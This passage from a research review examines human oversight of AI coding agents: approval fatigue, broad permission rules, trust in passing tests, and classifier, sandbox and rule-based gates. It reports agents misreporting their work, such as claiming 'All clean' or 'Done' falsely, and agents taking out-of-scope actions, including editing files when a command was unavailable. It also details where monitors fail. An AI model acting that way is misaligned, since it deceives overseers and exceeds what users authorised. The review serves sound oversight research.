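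The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Suppose that careful testers reject 30% of dangerous commands throughout a session and hasty testers reject 5%. If equal numbers of each see a dangerous command early, the overall rejection rate is 17.5%. If only hasty testers see one after 50 prompts, the rate is 5%.

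Some real decline is still likely. The drone and phone-app experiments followed the same people and found that they checked less or overrode more over time. The decline might come from learning rather than tiredness, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

People did much better in two other tests, where bad requests were common. The first was a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. They missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. By comparison, Anthropic's testers missed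 86% of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

In the second test, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of this overreach. Nearly a third of the overreach they approved was one fairly innocent action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they allowed 32%.

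These tests differ too much from Anthropic's for a direct comparison, and the game's author says that it is not an academic study. Still, the results fit the luggage-search experiments, in which people missed far more targets when targets were rare. People can therefore probably do better than the testers' 13.6% when faced with a dangerous command. That figure may reflect how they do when they have no particular reason to expect one, which is the normal situation for a developer.

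Staying alert in the game also led players to block safe commands. Players blocked 45% of requests to delete a project's build output, a routine step before rebuilding it. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

### When reading the prompt isn't enough

The threat that players missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the script, but the prompt showed only the familiar command. Players missed the three threats that worked this way 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

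Real prompts often have the same weakness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, and describes this as the least informative kind. It is natural for people to click faster when reading the prompt doesn't help them decide.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything the file contains. In 80 cases, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. (Some reports fell into both groups.) In most of the 105 cases, then, the user had not seen a prompt at all, though reports of damage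 can't show how many accidents the prompts prevented.

### Getting rid of the prompts

Claude Code users can avoid permission prompts by writing a rule that allows certain commands, clicking "don't ask again", or starting the agent in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

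Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules. The share of active users who had effectively let the agent run anything is nearly half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

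Evidence from outside Anthropic is consistent with this. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files developers had left in public code repositories. The table shows some of what these files let the agent do without asking.

| Permission | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Run the search tool "find", which can also start other programs | 29.0% |
| Delete any file with the command "rm" | 22.2% |
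| Exchange data with any web address through "curl" | 21.3% |
| Push changes to a shared code server | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Open a new shell and run anything in it | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything. Developers don't usually publish these files, so those who did may be less careful than most.

According to UpGuard, when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule that allows them in future. The rule has to be broader than the commands that prompted it, or it would rarely apply. A user who approves a few prompts in a hurry can therefore end up granting a permission that lasts for months.

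Developers sometimes have good reason to avoid prompts. Some run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, though Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the sessions that bypassed prompts ran in one. A narrow rule that automatically approves a harmless command also saves time at almost no risk.

If these rules mostly remove routine requests, they should lower the approval rate for the requests that remain, much as Chrome's override rate fell when the browser repeated fewer warnings. The reported rate rose instead between March and August. Better agents, less careful users or a change in how Anthropic counted could each explain the rise.

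People who choose to be asked don't necessarily check requests carefully. In one part of Yan's study, 35 participants set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. But when the assistant asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The two groups saw slightly different mixes of requests, because some participants had already allowed or forbidden certain kinds, but the group that set rules approved each of the seven actions at a higher rate.

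### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than they appear in logs and experiments, though many admit to lapses. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. When asked another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so the wording evidently affects the answers.

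A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones. "After that, I stopped caring," the interviewee said. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

Salerno and colleagues also asked what made people look more closely. About 77% checked requests more carefully if they involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment. About 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights.

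These sensible criteria mostly concern how much harm an action could do and whether it fits the task. But people have to notice that a request is unusual before they can apply them, which is hard if they have stopped reading the requests. People may also state stricter limits than they actually set. In the survey, 69% said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files and 23% said they never would, yet more than a fifth of the settings files that UpGuard collected allowed deletion without asking. The two samples contain different people, so this is only weak evidence of a gap.

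Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people about how closely they review seven types of action before approving them. The share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Respondents who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful than others about approving actions. Approving without close review can be reasonable when the action is familiar, and the survey did not ask whether anything had gone wrong.

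Respondents who knew about the risks were not more cautious. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. People who take more risks may come across more incidents, and those who tick many boxes in one part of a survey may do so in another.

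Respondents who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. There was no sign that they made up for this with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. Wu and colleagues compared independence in 11 kinds of work with the use of various safeguards and found no significant relationship in any of the 110 pairs.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Reading diffs may give them a better idea of what the agent is about to do, or they may simply be more careful people.

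### Fatigue, or another way of supervising?

There is a more favourable explanation for all this approving. People may stop checking each step because they have found a better way to supervise, by letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this reading with data from Claude Code. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

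Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, with new users approving each action beforehand and experienced users watching and intervening. If people were merely losing interest, they would probably interrupt less.

The rise in interruptions could have simpler causes. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer redirect the agent by rejecting a request, so they have to interrupt it instead. Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long and their chance of interrupting in any given minute stayed the same, a 5% rate per turn would rise to nearly 10%. Finally, users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have behaved differently from the beginning.

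Interruptions don't always increase as people give an agent more independence. Among Anthropic staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. They tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. They could manage without closer monitoring partly because they gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards. Several also treated a good plan as reliable evidence of what the agent had then done, though the agent may not have followed it.

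Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents were less capable. Larger surveys in 2026 had different results. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the one by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, but 40% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Many developers probably do both, depending on the task.

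People can miss defects even when they actively supervise an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising agents. The participants ran tests and inspected results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some tasks than on others.

Why people interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Stopping something dangerous was not among the common reasons listed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said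 they intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% did when it was about to run a risky command.

Some of this difference must reflect how rare risky commands are, but it also suggests that people who watch their agents mainly watch for poor work. That makes sense for most of what an agent does, because mistakes in code usually take time to build up, and the developer can undo them.

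Reading every prompt takes a lot of effort, so skimming may be reasonable when the agent can damage only files that are easy to restore.

Checking individual steps less closely is much riskier when the harm can't be undone, and in those cases fatigue fits the evidence better than a sensible shift of attention does. People who had sensibly moved their attention away from routine steps should still have stopped at a plainly dangerous one, as most players of the browser game did. Anthropic's testers mostly didn't, and they did worst after many prompts. The artificial setting may have exaggerated their failure, but developers' own accounts of clicking through familiar requests suggest that the setting didn't cause it. Watching the agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions in these cases. A developer who interrupts an agent after ten minutes on the wrong design loses only those ten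 minutes, but a command that deletes shared branches may finish before anyone has read it.

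## Does a passing check make people review code less?

Developers can ignore alarms, but they can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a passing check too readily. When the tests pass and the agent reports that the work is finished, a developer may see little reason to review the code. Whether it is safe to skip the review depends on how often passing code is wrong and on what the developer would have found by reading it.

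### How much is a pass worth?

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. For each problem, an agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), and the problem counts as solved if the patch passes certain tests. Several groups have since rechecked patches that passed.

*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes a study of three AI systems in which 7.8% of passing patches proved wrong when researchers ran all the existing tests. *UTBoost* (2025) used new tests and a corrected program for reading the results to identify 345 wrong patches that two versions of the benchmark had counted as passes. A later project, SWE-ABS, also used new tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (20%), according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

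The original tests often covered too few situations. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a function called PolyFit, whose test for missing data was too weak to reject an incorrect patch.

Stricter tests can be wrong too. The SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks and found that some tests for 53 of the tasks required details specific to the original human solution. The team fixed or removed these tests before its main evaluation, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions.

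Human reviewers set a higher standard than any of these tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' passing patches.

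Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually respond to feedback. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

Functional tests aren't designed to catch some of these faults. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark, therefore adds a reviewer's requirement to each task, along with an example patch that passes the functional test but breaks the requirement.

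A pass is also weaker evidence if the agent could run the check while it worked, because it could keep changing the code until the check passed. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that a passing score then doesn't show that the agent built what the user asked for.

### When a checker makes things worse

Suppose that a reviewer working alone catches a share h of all faults. A checker with recall r then examines the code first, and the reviewer catches only a share h′ of the faults that remain. Without the checker, 1 − h of the faults get through. With it, (1 − r)(1 − h′) do. The checker therefore makes things worse when:

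(1 − r)(1 − h′) > 1 − h

The table shows two cases in which the reviewer alone would catch half of all faults.

| Checker's recall (r) | Reviewer's catch rate after a pass (h′) | Missed without the checker | Missed with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 60% |

In the first case, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of faults than before, but the checker catches more than enough to offset this. In the second, the reviewer stops looking, and the checker catches too few faults to make up the difference. Catching one in six of the remaining faults would have been enough to break even.

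If a checker catches at least as many faults as the reviewer would catch alone, using it can't increase the total number missed, even if the reviewer stops looking. This assumes that somebody correctly fixes every fault the checker finds.

A reviewer can have a low h′ without having become careless. If the checker removes the obvious faults, the remaining ones are harder to find, so an equally careful reviewer will catch a smaller share of them.

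The total share of faults missed can also fall while the share rises for one kind of fault, because checkers catch some kinds better than others. In a hypothetical case, tests catch 80% of functional faults but no security faults, and a reviewer catches half of each kind without tests but only 20% of those that remain after the tests pass. Adding the tests cuts the share of functional faults missed from 50% to 16% but raises the share of security faults missed from 50% to 80%. If one fault in ten is a security fault, the overall share missed still falls from 50% to about 22%.

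### Do people look less closely after a pass?

Some developers say they use test results in place of reading the code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it easier to review test results than to go through the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as "a complete black box". Several acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

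Interviewees also tended to trust an agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," they said. Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, though both can make the same mistake.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agent-written code, while 56% said they inspected diffs. But half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

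Many researchers who program rely on an even weaker check. In the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected, the most common check was running the code, which often meant just seeing that it produced no errors. Only 19% of the accounts mentioned reading the code. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI tool than in themselves, and the reverse was true of experienced programmers.

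Careful reading seems to help. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, all but one of whom had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read code more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs and showed less automation bias. These are self-reports, and careful readers may differ from other developers in other ways. But careless readers may also overlook bugs they have already accepted, so the true difference could be larger than the survey suggests.

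The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to measuring h′. Participants used an agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code. Participants still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

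In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but the extra work was often uninformative, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to calculate a customer's bill but ignored refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily have exposed the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

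The experiment can't show whether the pass made people less careful, because every task had a check, so there were no unaided reviews to compare with. If the checks had caught 40% of all faults, for example, participants would have been worse off with them only if they could have found more than about 64% of faults unaided.

There is weak evidence that people relax quickly after a success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. However, only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

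Longer experience may have a similar effect. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers approved more and commented less on individual lines as they saw more pull requests written by agents. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025), 71 students' average trust in GitHub Copilot rose over ten days of use. But reviewers might reasonably approve more if the agents had improved, and the student survey measured trust, not how carefully the students read the code.

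Studies that predate coding agents give little sign that a passing check discourages review. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) summarises research in which successful automated builds were associated with more participation in code review. Reviewers may wait for a change to pass before reviewing it. The same paper cites a study of 685 projects in which automated checking reduced review comments by about one per pull request. Reviewers might have looked less closely, or the checks might have caught problems that reviewers would otherwise have raised.

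None of these studies ran a direct test, which would show reviewers the same faulty patch with either a passing result or no result and count the faults they found. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 professionals reviewed code with or without an automatically generated review, but this tests the effect of review comments rather than of a passing result. It is plausible that a pass lowers h′, but these studies don't measure by how much.

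### Confidence in insecure code

Security faults are a particular worry because code can pass all its tests and still be easy to attack. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The experiment tested early assistants, so it can't show how secure the code from today's agents is.

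Later studies suggest that people still don't check security carefully enough. In an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, also summarised by Bappy and colleagues, developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as to use the outdated MD5 method to protect data. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code.

Bappy and colleagues observed professional engineers completing security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant. None of them mentioned security in their first request, even those who had just discussed the relevant weaknesses in an interview. They also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. The study involved only 15 engineers and had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the assistant caused the lapse.

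### When the agent reports its own checks

Developers often read in the agent's summary that the tests passed, without seeing the results themselves. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), warns, "Your agent might claim something works without having actually tested it at all."

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. The reports came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rates may differ in private company projects.

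These figures cover every kind of claim, and the study gives no separate rate for claims about tests. It also classifies another 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. In 21 of these (6%), the agent misreported the outcome of a check. In 56 (17%), it treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of something it could not show. This collection includes only problems that users noticed, so the true proportions may differ.

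One agent ran a code checker and kept only a line of output showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the line confirmed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the program the plugin normally connects to. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

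An agent's report can mislead even when every test result in it is accurate. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its work to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished work that had missing or broken parts.

Another AI system can catch many of these claims if it has access to the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that flagged 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same underlying model to find such claims, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The detector still misses about one claim in eight, so a report that passes it could create the same false confidence as a passing test.

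### The cost of looking again

Reading less code after a check passes can be reasonable. Suppose that 40% of an agent's changes are faulty, and that tests catch 60% of the faulty ones without rejecting any good ones. About 21% of the changes that pass are then faulty. If reading a change takes 20 minutes and has a 50% chance of revealing a fault when there is one, and finding a fault early saves three hours, reading is worthwhile only when more than 22% of changes are faulty. The developer should therefore read every change if there are no tests, but can skip those that pass, since their fault rate is slightly below that threshold.

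If a better tool halved the reading time, the threshold would fall to 11%, and reading the passing changes would be worthwhile again.

People seem to rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort, according to research cited by O'Brien and colleagues. Felder and colleagues report that experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that making an AI's output easier to engage with can reduce over-reliance.

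Live programming is one way to reduce the effort of checking code. It shows the values a program produces as the programmer works on it, so the programmer doesn't have to work them out mentally. Ferdowsi and colleagues studied this as a way to check AI-generated code, and Felder and colleagues report that live execution changes how programmers inspect such code. However, Yang and colleagues note that one participant in Ferdowsi's study still relied on a comment describing something the code did not do.

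Review can take more effort with agents, because developers have to understand code they didn't write. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% found this very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand.

Making code quick to run removes only part of the effort of checking it, because someone still has to think of the right thing to test. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could run the code on any input in a panel on the same screen. Yet in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect, they never produced evidence that could have exposed it. For example, testing a refund would have taken seconds, but they first had to suspect that refunds might be wrong.

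## What works better than asking people to approve every action?

Developers who don't want to approve every action can use a classifier to approve or block actions, confine the agent to a sandbox, write rules in advance, or have the agent ask fewer, better questions. Researchers and companies have tested all of these methods, though rarely on the same tasks. Judging any of them requires knowing at least how many harmful actions it lets through and how much legitimate work it blocks.

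### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the classifier, which mainly checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Edits inside the project are exempt because the user can review them through version control.

Auto mode keeps the user's narrow rules but suspends the broadest ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program. The broad rules would let the commands most capable of doing damage run without a classifier check.

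The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about each action the filter flags. It compares the action with more than twenty rules, then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in the human, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, so a short session that reaches twenty blocks probably has a real problem. Three false alarms in a row can happen more easily, because an agent may retry much the same harmless command.

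Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real actions) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged consent, for example by treating the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for a new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

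Giving the classifier the agent's own messages and the results of its commands didn't help either. In Anthropic's test, it did worse on the dangerous actions, perhaps because the agent's account of its work made those actions sound reasonable. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore seem to help mainly by preventing false alarms, though the classifier also misreads them when it misses a dangerous action.

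### Did auto mode prevent harm in real use?

In August 2026, Anthropic compared manually approved sessions with auto-mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

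These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was overall. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the result. The flagging rates might well differ. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode, and a longer session contains more for a safety system to flag.

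Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so users who followed that advice kept their most dangerous work under manual approval. That alone could produce more serious accidents in the manual group.

The grading is also uncertain, because a model that misreads consent in the same way as the classifier would miss some of the harm that the classifier let through, making auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than typical manual approval, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

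### When the request is ambiguous

Independent researchers got far worse results than 17% when they tested these classifiers on requests that leave the permitted scope unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

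Part of the problem was that the classifier never examines edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files to get the same effect. But even among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

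In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so the researchers found no clear sign that the checkers could distinguish between them.

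The checkers often lacked the information needed to tell whether an action was in scope. One request was to delete old files from a range of experiments. It didn't specify whose files, but the benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

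| Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67% differs from its 54% in the live runs because its verdicts varied. The checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them.)

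Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one gave no such improvement. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger models missed slightly more. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage questions, which the product treats as a block.

Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

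In the branch case, the user could have prevented the mistake by writing "only my local branches". Answering one question about scope at the start would take less time than approving every command, and only the user can answer it. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so every sentence was correct and complete. Real users may not think of the restriction that matters until the agent has broken it.

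Even a clear restriction leaves two problems. The first is that a command alone may not show whether it breaks the restriction. For example, a command to cancel job 4173 doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate test across several models, checkers given the rules and only the agent's commands missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations. When they also received the results of the agent's earlier commands, they missed 4%. Anthropic withholds those results from its checker because they may contain hostile text, but this can make the checker miss more out-of-scope actions.

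The second is that a checker may rate an action as unauthorised and allow it anyway. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually included that the action was small or reversible.

### Asking only at the edge of a sandbox

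A sandbox removes the need for most approvals by limiting what the agent can reach. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It asks for approval only when it needs to do something outside those limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but with Auto-review, a separate agent judged them instead. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, so the user had to answer only three questions.

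The sandbox alone cut prompts by about 93% compared with asking about everything. The reduction will vary by project, because one that constantly downloads packages crosses the sandbox's boundary more often. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, since the user has to configure each new capability. Some Codex users avoid the boundary with very broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

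OpenAI's reviewer has much the same job as Anthropic's classifier, but it can run read-only commands to investigate before it decides. In OpenAI's tests, it blocked 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer therefore rarely gets in the way, but its approval rate, like people's own, is little evidence of accuracy. The 90.3% depends heavily on the choice of cases, as Codex's high miss rate on ambiguous tasks shows.

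A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. An agent that is allowed to edit the project folder can delete a week of unsaved changes there without crossing any boundary, and Auto-review never examines the command.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command in a sandbox to see what it does before deciding whether to allow it. Caper first saves a copy of the agent's environment, then runs the command and records its effects. A model compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

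Classifiers and people usually judge a command by its text, a weakness that Caper addresses. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but it does whatever the project's settings specify, and in one of the researchers' examples it deletes the source code. Caper would detect that the source files were missing.

Caper's runs ended in harm 6.7% of the time on a benchmark of 682 tasks in which carelessly following a request causes harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On a second benchmark, where familiar commands ran tools that secretly destroyed files, the harm rate was 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built the second benchmark around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the first is the fairer comparison.

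Caper can't undo anything that happens on another computer, so it turns the network off and reports attempted connections. It could show that an agent had tried to contact the server that holds the team's branches, but it couldn't safely test deleting them, and it would still have to work out what the user meant.

### Rules written in advance

A user can also decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan compared this with two other methods in the experiment with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised an assistant through a scripted, simulated day. The whole study took them about 11 minutes on average. One group approved or rejected each of the assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's tasks. In a second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the person. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of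 action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time on decisions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

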